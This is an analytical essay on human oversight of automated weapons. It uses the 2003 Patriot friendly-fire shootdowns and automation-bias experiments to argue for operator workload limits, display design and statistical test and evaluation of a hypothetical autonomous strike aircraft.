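In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew saw the missile's symbol coming directly towards them, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent a friend-or-foe challenge, got no reply and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

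The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found faults in almost everything that had led the crew to trust the symbol. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on missiles available worldwide rather than on the known Iraqi threat, which made them so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them.

The aircraft's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes needed to check it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It therefore lacked the wider air picture that might have shown a friendly aircraft returning.

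Patriot crews had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The board also faulted the rules of engagement, the aircraft's route and the instructions for flying without a working transponder. The Ministry of Defence adds that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

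US investigators put more weight on the transponder. They concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and in accordance with procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That finding is fair to the crew, but it also shows that the procedures were seriously flawed, because a crew that followed them still killed two allies.

### The F/A-18

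On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported one of them to a command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre designated it as a missile too. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. According to the official summary quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Patriot missiles then destroyed the aircraft, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

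A second opinion helps only if the person giving it could have reached a different conclusion. Three groups had looked at the threat, but the extra reports strengthened the error. The same thing happened to Ramos's platoon in Afghanistan, where every source pointed to the wrong place.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account of the last step. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that after the Tornado accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired. When electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track, the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no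 ballistic missile to intercept, and the missile's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

The Post instead reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The official summary, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, refers to an order bringing the battery "to launch status", which is consistent with Hawley's version. If Hawley is right, nobody knowingly consented to fire, because the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. On his account, the standby setting, introduced as a safeguard, meant that an order to prepare the battery caused it to fire.

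The inquiries also differed on blame. US Central Command saw no grounds for disciplinary action, according to The Washington Post. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what they were trained to do.

### A system that was usually right

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Over 30 days, the system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period.

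Two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties is about 4.9 in 100,000, close to the false-target rate that the example aircraft's requirement allows. The comparison is rough, since a Patriot radar might detect the same flight many times or not at all. Even at this low rate, two of the eleven targets engaged were friendly, because there were so few real missiles.

The board blamed a largely automatic way of operating that would have suited heavy missile attacks, weak sharing of information between air defence systems, and the encrypted identification system, whose poor performance training exercises had already exposed. It called for more operator oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns to argue that the way armed forces buy and develop software contributes to accidents.

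Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. That mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where far fewer objects could be mistaken for a target. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications, but didn't substantially lengthen their training. Similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

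Human decisions can fail in the same way on a crewed ship. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after misidentifying it as an anti-ship missile. Both aircrew ejected safely. A second missile missed another jet by about 100 feet. *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025) reports that investigators faulted the decision to fire and found a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a decision looks wrong. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that a radio call of "Stop shooting at us" reached the strike group, but no orders followed in the next few minutes. The power to refuse therefore has to include a clear rule on who may stop an engagement without holding a meeting first.

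### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

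People changed their answers in 23% of advised rounds. Random advice should contradict the first answer about half the time. If nearly all the changes followed a contradiction, people gave way in almost half of those cases. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who had done well during practice also switched less. A short course that makes operators feel familiar with AI might therefore increase their trust in it more than it improves their judgement, although the study compared existing groups and didn't test a course.

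These results measure how much the advice influenced participants better than they measure error. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in unhurried practice, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses no accuracy on average by taking advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. For rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimates, adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

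Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the matched public hardly responded to the description. This is encouraging, because a display can show how thoroughly the software has been tested for the current conditions.

The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which it treats as aversion to algorithms. That figure looks unreliable because it seems to include rounds in which people kept an answer that the advice had just confirmed. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 AI-advised rounds, and the analysis counts 516. Counting only the rounds in which the advice contradicted the cadet should have given about half as many.

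### From a survey to combat

The cadets' lower error rate doesn't prove that military training works, because Kahn and colleagues didn't test the cause and the two surveys took place three years apart. The cadets also scored higher during practice, 77% against the public's 52%, although the adjusted estimates account for this.

Combat could make the bias worse. The participants weren't tired or afraid, and had no other work. They received wrong advice about half the time, whereas a weapon's software would usually be right. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation errors when the assistance is consistently accurate. Every participant also had to answer before seeing the advice, while an operator whose screen already shows "radar vehicle" may never form an independent opinion.

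Combat could also make some operators more careful, because a mistake can kill someone. Experienced operators know their equipment better than cadets who have had five practice rounds. The experiments are good evidence that the bias exists and differs between groups, but their percentages are not suitable for direct use in a safety case.

Even a good human check can't make up for identification software that produces too many false targets. Suppose the example aircraft's operator approved wrong identifications at the cadets' rate of 8.3%. With four false detections per search, as in the earlier example, the operator would give about one wrong approval every three searches.

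### Twelve requests in ten minutes

Now suppose one operator supervises several of these aircraft and receives twelve approval requests in ten minutes. Each takes 40 seconds to check, so checking fills

12 × 40 = 480 of 600 seconds,

or 80% of the operator's time. This seems to leave a comfortable margin, but requests don't arrive evenly spaced. If they arrive at random and checking times vary exponentially, with many short checks and a few long ones, the average wait before checking starts is

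0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) × 40 = 160 seconds.

A truck moving at 10 metres a second can drive 1.6 kilometres during the average wait of 160 seconds. That average assumes requests keep arriving at the same rate long enough for the queue to settle, so the average wait in a single ten-minute burst would be shorter. If every check took exactly 40 seconds, the long-run average would be 80 seconds.

| Requests in ten minutes | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 30 seconds |
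|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 10 seconds | 11% |
| 6 | 40% | 27 seconds | 26% |
| 9 | 60% | 60 seconds | 44% |
| 12 | 80% | 160 seconds | 69% |
| 14 | 93% | 560 seconds | 89% |

The approval worked out earlier expires 30 seconds after the camera takes the picture. With twelve requests in the queue, most pictures would be too old before the operator opened them. Even without a queue, a 40-second check takes longer than the approval lasts. The operator could spend the first 28 seconds on things that change slowly, such as the map, the reported positions of friendly units and the rules of engagement, then call up a new picture and use the remaining 12 seconds to check it and send the commands. This keeps the approval valid only if the aircraft can still find the truck when the operator reaches that request.

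Operators can also shorten the queue by checking less carefully. An operator who cuts each check to 20 seconds reduces the average wait from 160 seconds to 13. A commander who monitors only response times would see this as a large improvement.

### A display that makes refusal possible

OSP-6 states that the operator should know, in every phase of a mission, when autonomous behaviours are in use. The tactical director in Hawley's account lacked this knowledge. A control marked "ready" should not fire a weapon in one mode and prepare it in another. If it must do both, the display should show the consequence beside the control, for example "Launcher will fire automatically".

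For the example aircraft, the display should show the picture first, prompt the operator to say what is there, and only then show the software's answer. This takes a few more seconds but makes the operator's judgement more independent of the software's. The display should also show the age of the picture, the time left on the approval, and whether the warhead is unarmed, arming, armed or in an unknown state. After a break in the link, it should mark the last status report as old instead of leaving "unarmed" on the screen.

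Uncertainty is harder to display well. An operator who sees "Radar vehicle, 94 per cent" is likely to approve, even though the true probability may be far lower. It is more useful to display "Radar vehicle or weather station; not tested at this viewing angle", which gives the operator something to check. The display should also show when the camera hasn't covered the whole 300-metre circle, because the picture may look empty only because the camera hasn't viewed the clinic.

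DSP-15 calls for common controls and displays for similar functions, so that an operator who changes systems doesn't have to relearn where the abort switch is. The Department of Defense also wants the operations that occur most often, or affect safety most, to be the easiest to perform. It would be dangerous to apply that advice to firing. The controls for refusing and aborting should be easy to use and always in the same place, while approval should take a deliberate action that the operator can't complete by habit. The department's notes also call for acknowledgement when the operator cancels a command, which matters because pressing "cancel" doesn't show that the aircraft received the cancellation.

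### Comparing the remedies

Giving each operator fewer aircraft is the most dependable remedy, because the other remedies need time to work. Cutting the requests from twelve to six reduces the average wait from 160 seconds to 27. Identification software that sends fewer false targets for approval would also reduce the load. The programme should base the limit on the number of requests at the busiest time, since four aircraft over a desert may produce less work than one over a town.

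A second operator can shorten the wait or provide a second check, but not both for the same request. If two operators share the queue and each request goes to whoever is free, the average wait falls to about 8 seconds, but only one person checks each target. If both must check every request in turn, with similar checking times, the average total wait doubles to 320 seconds. The second check is worth that delay only if the second reviewer has different information, doesn't see the first answer and can block the strike alone. Otherwise it risks repeating the F/A-18 accident, where agreement made people more confident. A programme could reserve the second review for doubtful cases or targets near civilians.

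Under the approval version's authority table, a strike request is refused if the operator does not answer before it expires, so an overloaded operator misses targets instead of authorising strikes unseen. This default is easy to implement and should be compulsory for this aircraft. But it does not stop an operator from pressing "approve" just to clear the queue, so the programme must also accept expired requests without treating them as poor performance.

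Separate arm and fire controls prevent slips and give the operator a moment to reconsider, but an operator who mistakes a weather station for a radar truck will still perform both actions correctly.

Instructors can correct that false belief by inserting test cases into training without warning, with wrong labels and high confidence scores. They should also include correct labels, because otherwise an operator who refuses everything would get a perfect score. Some exercises should make errors rare, since a trainee who expects every third label to be wrong will be more alert than an operator who hasn't seen a mistake for a month. This training addresses the Army board's criticism of Patriot crews, who according to Hawley had practised "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking. It can't make up for a queue that leaves operators no time to think.

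### When slow consent costs lives

A serious objection is that careful checking can take too long to protect the people the weapon is meant to defend. If eight missiles approach a base and will hit within a minute, an operator who needs 40 seconds to check each one can finish only one check, and even a perfect refusal button does not protect people from the other seven.

Despite the criticism of Patriot, Hawley accepts that defence against such saturation attacks needs a high level of automation. Operators who trust the system too little can also cause deaths. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging without its specific approval. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of action, because there is often too little time to get approval to engage a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

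Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised autonomous weapons from its special senior review when they defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and engage objects, not people. The operator of such a defence makes the main decision earlier, by switching on automatic mode for a particular place and threat, and then watches for reasons to stop it. The exception is reasonable because the threat is coming towards a known location, its speed and path can distinguish it from most other objects, and waiting may remove any chance of defence.

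Those grounds can disappear while the weapon stays the same. In Iraq, Patriot faced nine missiles over 30 days, not a continuous saturation attack, and many friendly aircraft were flying. A defensive system should therefore have options between fully manual and fully automatic operation. It could engage fast ballistic tracks automatically but require consent to fire on anything that might be an aircraft, and return to requiring consent when a massed attack ends. The false track in Hawley's account would still be dangerous under that rule, so commanders would also need to keep friendly aircraft out of the area where automatic fire is allowed.

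The example aircraft can't use this exception, because it searches for trucks over populated land and can usually return home if the operator doesn't answer. Delay may still lead to the deaths of friendly aircrew if a surviving radar guides a missile at them. The commander can deal with that risk by delaying the aircrew's flight, changing their route or assigning more operators to the search, none of which is possible once an incoming missile is a minute away.

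## Testing whether the safeguards work

A programme can test whether a fuze survives a fall, whether an expired command still works and whether a tired operator refuses a bad strike, but each question needs a different kind of test. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that no single method produces enough evidence, and recommends combining the results of several methods into one argument that the system is safe.

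For the example aircraft, the evidence might divide like this:

| Safeguard | Most useful evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-and-arm device | Design inspection; drop, vibration and temperature tests | Rough handling that nobody thought to test |
| Barriers that must not fail together | Fault tree | A shared cause that isn't in the tree |
| Command checks and run-time monitor | Formal proof, or a test of every state | A rule that engineers wrote down wrongly |
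| Identification software | Large statistical trials on objects new to the developer | Objects and decoys unlike those in the trials |
| Operator's consent | Trials with ordinary crews and a realistic workload | Crews who take more care because testers are watching |
| Abort and lost-link behaviour | Many link cuts on a test bench, then flights under jamming | Kinds of jamming that nobody tried |

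### Drop tests and fault trees

Fuze engineers inspect the design for any single fault that could arm the warhead. They then drop, shake, heat and freeze sample fuzes under MIL-STD-331, the US standard for fuze tests. These tests can't measure a failure rate as low as one in a million, but they can check the claims a fault tree relies on, such as how well a barrier works.

According to DEVCOM Armaments Center, the main purpose of the fault tree is to show that no single failure can defeat the design. The exact probability at the top of the tree matters less, and an analysis that depends on probabilities below one in a trillion doesn't serve that purpose. A good production and inspection record should also carry little weight, because the design itself has to provide the safety. The tree should include human errors too, such as fitting the wrong part, skipping an assembly step or mislabeling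 something.

Even a careful fault tree includes only the failures that someone thought of. In one of the centre's examples, certified components failed because someone had marked them with the word "pass". Review boards therefore insist on knowing exactly how a fuze works, and a manufacturer can't keep part of the design secret from them.

### Testing every state

The command checks on the example aircraft are easier to test completely, because there are few of them and each gives a yes or a no. Five checks have 32 possible combinations of results. The aircraft has seven states, the link is either working or lost, and the command may be to arm, fire or abort. That makes

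32 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 1,344 cases,

which a computer can run in moments. Only one of them should arm the warhead: an arm command that passes all five checks while the link works, the aircraft has an approved target and the warhead is unarmed. Only one should start a dive.

Some faults appear only after a particular sequence of events, such as an arm command, a lost link, a restart and a repeated fire command. With ten possible events, there are a million sequences of six. Model checking, a kind of formal verification, avoids having to run them one by one. Engineers describe the software as a finite set of states, and a tool explores every state that any sequence can reach. The tool looks for violations of a rule, such as that an aircraft that loses its link before the dive must never dive without a new picture, a new approval and new commands.

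The guidebook also covers theorem proving, in which engineers build a mathematical proof with interactive software, and static analysis, which examines code without running it. DoD cautions that formal methods need costly specialists, can become too slow for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. Formal methods are poorly suited to identification software because it has no complete written rule to check against. They suit the run-time monitor much better, provided that its designers avoid adding features.

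A proof also depends on what the engineers put into the model. If they leave out restarts, the proof doesn't cover them. If they enter the deadline in minutes but the aircraft's clock counts seconds, the aircraft can attack at the wrong time even if the proof is flawless.

### One requirement, from hazard to test result

Reviewers should be able to trace each test result back to the danger that prompted the test. Here is one complete chain for the example aircraft, with fictional results.

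| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Mishap | Engagement of an unintended target |
| Hazard | After a break in the link, the aircraft acts on an old fire command and hits an ambulance that has since reached the truck |
| Precepts | DSP-7 on safe changes of state; DSP-11 on safe states after a failure |
| Requirement | If the link is silent for 2 seconds while the warhead is armed and the dive hasn't begun, the aircraft cancels every arm and fire command and never performs it later, even after a restart |
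| Design | The run-time monitor stores the cancellation in memory that survives a restart |
| Proof | A model check finds no route from the lost link to a dive without a new approval and new commands |
| Bench test | Testers cut the link to a real flight computer at 3,000 random moments, with restarts and repeated messages mixed in |
| First result | One failure: after a restart, the computer performs a saved fire command |
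| Correction | Engineers fix the software, add restarts to the model and repeat the proof |
| Second result | 3,000 new link cuts, no failures |
| Flight test | 20 flights with jamming and an inert warhead, no failures |

The proof missed the fault because the model did not include restarts. The flights would almost certainly have missed it too, because a failure that happens once in 3,000 link cuts is unlikely to turn up in 20 flights. After the correction, the testers had to restart their count of successes from zero, because the earlier ones came from different software.

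### How many trials without a failure

The testers chose 3,000 link cuts because of a short calculation. Suppose the aircraft fails in a fraction *p* of independent trials. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the true failure rate is as bad as *p*, testers want this chance to be small, so that a clean run is unlikely to be luck. For a confidence of *C*, they set it equal to 1 − *C*:

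(1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − *C*.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

For a limit of one in a thousand and a confidence of 95%, this is

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2,

or 2,995 trials after rounding up. For small failure rates, *n* is roughly 3 divided by *p*. Confidence of 95% doesn't mean that the aircraft has a 95% chance of being good enough. It means that an aircraft exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in 20.

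Each failure raises the number of trials needed for the same claim.

| Limit on the failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 4.5 in 100,000 | 66,571 | about 105,400 | about 139,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

The third row shows the false-target rate that the example aircraft's requirement allows. If the identification software makes one mistake in 66,571 trials, the testers can claim only that the rate is below 7.1 in 100,000, which is not enough to meet the requirement. A test plan that allows for one mistake needs 58% more trials.

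Testers have to choose the test plan before they start. If they plan for 66,571 trials without a failure, see one failure and then extend the test to 105,400 trials, software whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%, and rises further if they extend the test again after each new failure.

A zero-failure test can also reject software that meets the requirement. Software with half the permitted error rate would pass only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, its error rate would need to be about 28 times lower than the permitted rate. A manufacturer can reasonably ask for a test plan that allows a few failures, as long as the manufacturer pays for the extra trials.

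### A thousand pictures of one lorry

The formula works only for independent trials. A camera that films a parked lorry for 40 seconds at 25 frames a second produces 1,000 pictures, but software that gets the first one right will probably get most of the others right too. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials. For *m* pictures of one vehicle, it is

*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

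where ρ measures how closely the results for the same vehicle agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 pictures are worth about two trials. If it is only 0.1, they are worth about ten, and no number of further pictures of that lorry can push the figure past ten. The correction is rough for very rare errors, but a manufacturer who reports "a million test images" should still have to say how many vehicles were in them.

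Testers can realistically reach 66,571 separate vehicles in ordinary traffic. They would need 167 searches, flown without a warhead, of an area with 400 vehicles other than the target, if each search encountered different ones. Vehicles that resemble the target are harder to test because there are few of them. At five lookalikes per search, the same flights would produce only about 830 encounters with friendly radars or weather stations, many of them probably repeats. Even if all 830 were independent and the software made no mistakes, the testers could show only that its error rate on lookalikes is below 0.36%, which is 80 times looser than the overall limit. They need to seek out lookalikes deliberately and report those results separately.

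A test also loses value if the developer has already seen the test objects. In its manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD (2024) calls for an independent set of data that testers don't share with the developer. The data should represent real operations and include examples unlike those in the training data. The department also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the training data and the place where the system will operate. If the developer corrects the software using the pictures it got wrong, those pictures are no longer independent, so testers need a reserve of pictures the developer hasn't seen.

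### What simulation can add

Simulation lets testers try snow, smoke, broken sensors and failed links without flying. The guidebook envisages running software through trillions of scenarios on powerful computers. At one second each, a trillion scenarios would take one computer about 31,700 years and 10,000 computers a little over three years, so testers still have to choose which scenarios to run. DoD also points out that some decision software may run properly only in real time, which removes much of the advantage of simulation.

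One way to choose test conditions is combinatorial testing. If twelve factors such as light, rain, camera angle and traffic each have five settings, there are about 244 million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings. They would expose a failure that occurs only when dusk and rain coincide, but might miss one that also requires a steep camera angle.

Simulation can then extend the field trials. Testers fly the aircraft in a range of conditions and simulate the same conditions. If the results agree, the testers have some reason to trust the simulation for conditions in between, such as a camera angle of 37 degrees if they flew at 30 and 45. They have much less reason to trust it for night if they flew only by day. DoD recommends running the aircraft's actual software in the simulation where practical. It also prefers simulations that the government owns,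 so that the developer isn't evaluating its own system.

The comparison should cover the spread of results as well as the average. If the aircraft detects trucks at 4 kilometres on average in both the field tests and the simulation, but the field results range from 2 to 6 kilometres and the simulated ones only from 3.8 to 4.2, the simulation has left out something important. Testers should also record the simulation's predictions before they fly. Otherwise they may keep adjusting the simulation until it matches flights they have already seen.

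Simulated rates of rare errors are the hardest to validate. To confirm a simulated false-target rate of 4.5 in 100,000 in the field, testers would need about as many real vehicles as the simulation was meant to save. They can instead compare something more common, such as the scores the software gives to real and simulated ordinary lorries. If real lorries come close to the attack threshold more often than simulated ones, the simulation probably underestimates false targets. Matching scores are some evidence that the simulation is accurate, but the rare extremes could still differ.

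Simulation is therefore more trustworthy for timing, navigation and lost links than for how objects look. Engineers have good equations for how far an aircraft travels in two seconds, but nothing comparable for how a muddy weather station looks under trees. In experiments by Eker and colleagues, artificial infrared images gave only part of the benefit of real ones.

After simulation and before testing the finished weapon, testers can run the software on a substitute aircraft. DoD suggests that they could start with an aircraft as simple as a foam hobby model and progress to a modified fighter. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has recommended that test policy require more repeated testing and the use of digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep in step with a real system. DoD accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

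### Jamming and lost sensors

DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A single test showing that the aircraft flies home when its radio is switched off wouldn't be enough to meet this requirement.

Jamming often disrupts only part of the link, so the operator may receive pictures while the aircraft receives no commands, or the reverse. Messages may also arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. Testers should break the link in every aircraft state and at the most awkward moments, such as just after an arm command or halfway through a handover between operators. They can fly with an inert warhead and record whether a live one would have armed.

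A sensor that fails but still produces plausible output is more worrying than one that stops working, because the failure is harder to notice. A frozen camera picture, for example, can pass for a live one. Testers can feed the aircraft an old image with a new time stamp to see whether any safeguard detects it. They can also disable the camera and the radio receiver one at a time, to check that the identification software declines to identify a target when it has lost the sensor it needs for confirmation.

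Some failures need to be tested together because they can have the same cause. Jamming may interrupt the command link and satellite navigation at the same time, which leaves the boundary check without a good position when the operator can't intervene. The earlier calculation put the monitor's trigger 210 metres inside the boundary, assuming a position error of no more than 20 metres. If jamming raises that error to 200 metres, the trigger has to move to 390 metres inside the boundary. Testers need to measure the error under jamming before they can know which distance to use.

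Testers should also have a separate team try to fool the aircraft. DoD recommends such adversarial testing but warns that the team's assumptions about the enemy may be wrong. If the team finds a decoy that works, testers should not average that result into an error rate, because an enemy who finds the same trick will use it again.

### Trials with ordinary crews

The DoD's operational test manual treats people as part of the system. Testers have to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. It also calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

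If a programme wants to show that operators approve fewer than one in ten of the software's wrong identifications, the zero-failure rule requires them to refuse 29 wrong identifications in a row. Operators with the West Point cadets' error rate of 8.3% would be within the limit but would pass this test only about 8% of the time. The programme would do better with a longer trial that allows some mistakes.

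Wrong requests also have to be rare in the tests, as in training. If one request in 50 is wrong, an operator must check 1,450 requests to encounter 29 wrong ones. At 40 seconds each, that takes about 16 hours. Testers should divide those hours among many operators, because 29 correct refusals by one careful person are little evidence of how others would perform. Some of the hours should include the worst workload, such as when several aircraft send their requests at once after a five-minute break in the link. Testers should record how many of these requests expire, how many wrong ones the operator approves, and how quickly the queue shrinks.

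In the approval version, this effort could save at least as much testing as it adds. If crews reliably catch nine wrong identifications in ten, the software can make ten times as many for the same number of wrong strikes. The testers would then need 6,656 vehicles without a failure instead of 66,571. Because the argument now rests on two results, each at 95% confidence, the combined confidence could be as low as 90%. The lower number is also valid only if the crews faced mistakes that the software really makes. Operators will refuse to strike a bus, but if the software mistakes a weather station for a target, they may well make the same mistake.

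### Current guidance

The autonomy guidebook gives non-binding advice on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still changing the system. Its companion for AI is DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

The operational test manual, in force since December 2024, contains binding procedures. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score for success), generative AI and other advanced types until test methods for them mature. The manual covers the example aircraft's identification software. If the manufacturer had trained the attack planner by reinforcement learning, the manual's procedures wouldn't apply to the planner, although the directive would still require rigorous testing of the aircraft.

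The manual requires the systems it covers to be tested against attempts to corrupt the training data or deceive the model. A newer manual from the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the War Department, addresses developmental testing of cyber defences (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*).

Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI. The ministry's main safety standard for contractors, Defence Standard 00-56, calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. The American guidebook recommends the same kind of document, which it calls an "assurance case". A safety case is a good format for this aircraft because whoever writes it must explain why 167 searches over one country's roads should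 count as evidence about searches over another's.

### Who checks the tests

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational tests of major US weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that the law doesn't require and to cut its civilian staff. He estimated the changes would save $300 million a year and reduce "bureaucratic overhead", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

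In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff who assess individual weapons said they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

The figures that GAO obtained show a deep cut and a partial recovery.

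| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Posts for air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Posts for land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |

The office's list of programmes to oversee also shrank, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It still had about 3.8 programmes per authorised post in January 2026, up from 3.0 before the cuts.

In a letter dated 12 August 2026, senators called the decision "costly and reckless" and complained that the department had provided no analysis to justify it (Senator Warren's office, 2026). DOT&E warns that inadequate test resources compromise the department's ability to test and field effective weapons.

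A small, cheap aircraft like the one in the example might never have been on the office's list. The directive requires realistic testing whether or not the office oversees a programme, so the cuts don't reduce the manufacturer's duties, but they leave fewer outsiders who could notice that 66,571 "trials" were pictures of the same few lorries. Staff also told GAO that the armed services might use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. A commander who receives such a weapon should ask for the test data as well as the conclusion.

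Public statements about armed drones can be of little help in judging whether safeguards work. The Army has said that tests of its HEX safe-and-arm device were successful, but that doesn't establish a failure rate without the number of trials and the test conditions. The Atalef incidents that N12 reported also lack a total number of flights, and ten incidents in 500 flights would be a rate 100 times higher than ten in 50,000.

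Patriot isn't an unmanned system, but its wrong engagements in Iraq can be stated as a rate, 4.9 per 100,000 coalition sorties. If every sortie had been an independent trial, the true rate could have been as high as 15 per 100,000 at 95% confidence, more than three times the rate the example aircraft's requirement allows.

### Is adequate testing possible?

It may be impossible to test learning software adequately in an open environment. The autonomy guidebook lists weather, terrain, traffic, friendly forces and enemy actions, and estimates that the combinations could easily run to billions or trillions. An engineer who tests a bridge under one load can calculate how it will behave under a slightly heavier one. Learned software may have no underlying physics to support such a calculation, so a correct answer in one test doesn't guarantee a correct answer when conditions change slightly. DoD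 accepts that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, and that many of the worst failures are very rare.

The number of possible combinations doesn't affect how many tests are needed, because it isn't part of the zero-failure formula. A random sample of 66,571 encounters gives the same confidence whether there are a million possible encounters or a trillion, much as a pollster doesn't need a bigger sample for a bigger country. But the sample has to come from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and those are hard to know before a war.

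Testers have a much better idea of what to sample when the aircraft's use is narrowly limited, for example to attacking only two models of military radar, in daylight, in one stretch of desert and for two hours. Fixing six of the twelve factors in the earlier example reduces the number of combinations from 244 million to 15,625. The requirement is also easier to meet in emptier country. With 40 other vehicles in the area instead of 400, the software can have ten times the false-target rate and still be right in 99% of its detections, so 6,656 clean trials are enough. DoD recommends a similar approach, task-based certification, in which a system first qualifies for limited tasks and gains others as the evidence grows.

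This reply is convincing as long as the aircraft can enforce the limits itself. The run-time monitor can check position, time and camera angle, but not whether an ally has brought in a new type of radar truck since the tests or whether the desert is still empty. If a column of refugees drives in an hour after launch, the number of other vehicles may rise from 40 to 400. The expected number of false detections would then rise tenfold, even with the aircraft still within every limit in the software.

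The reply is even weaker when there is an enemy, because random sampling is weak evidence of how the safeguards will perform against someone looking for the one case the testers missed. More trials of the same kind won't fix that. It's safer to assume some decoys will work and to ask what happens when they do.

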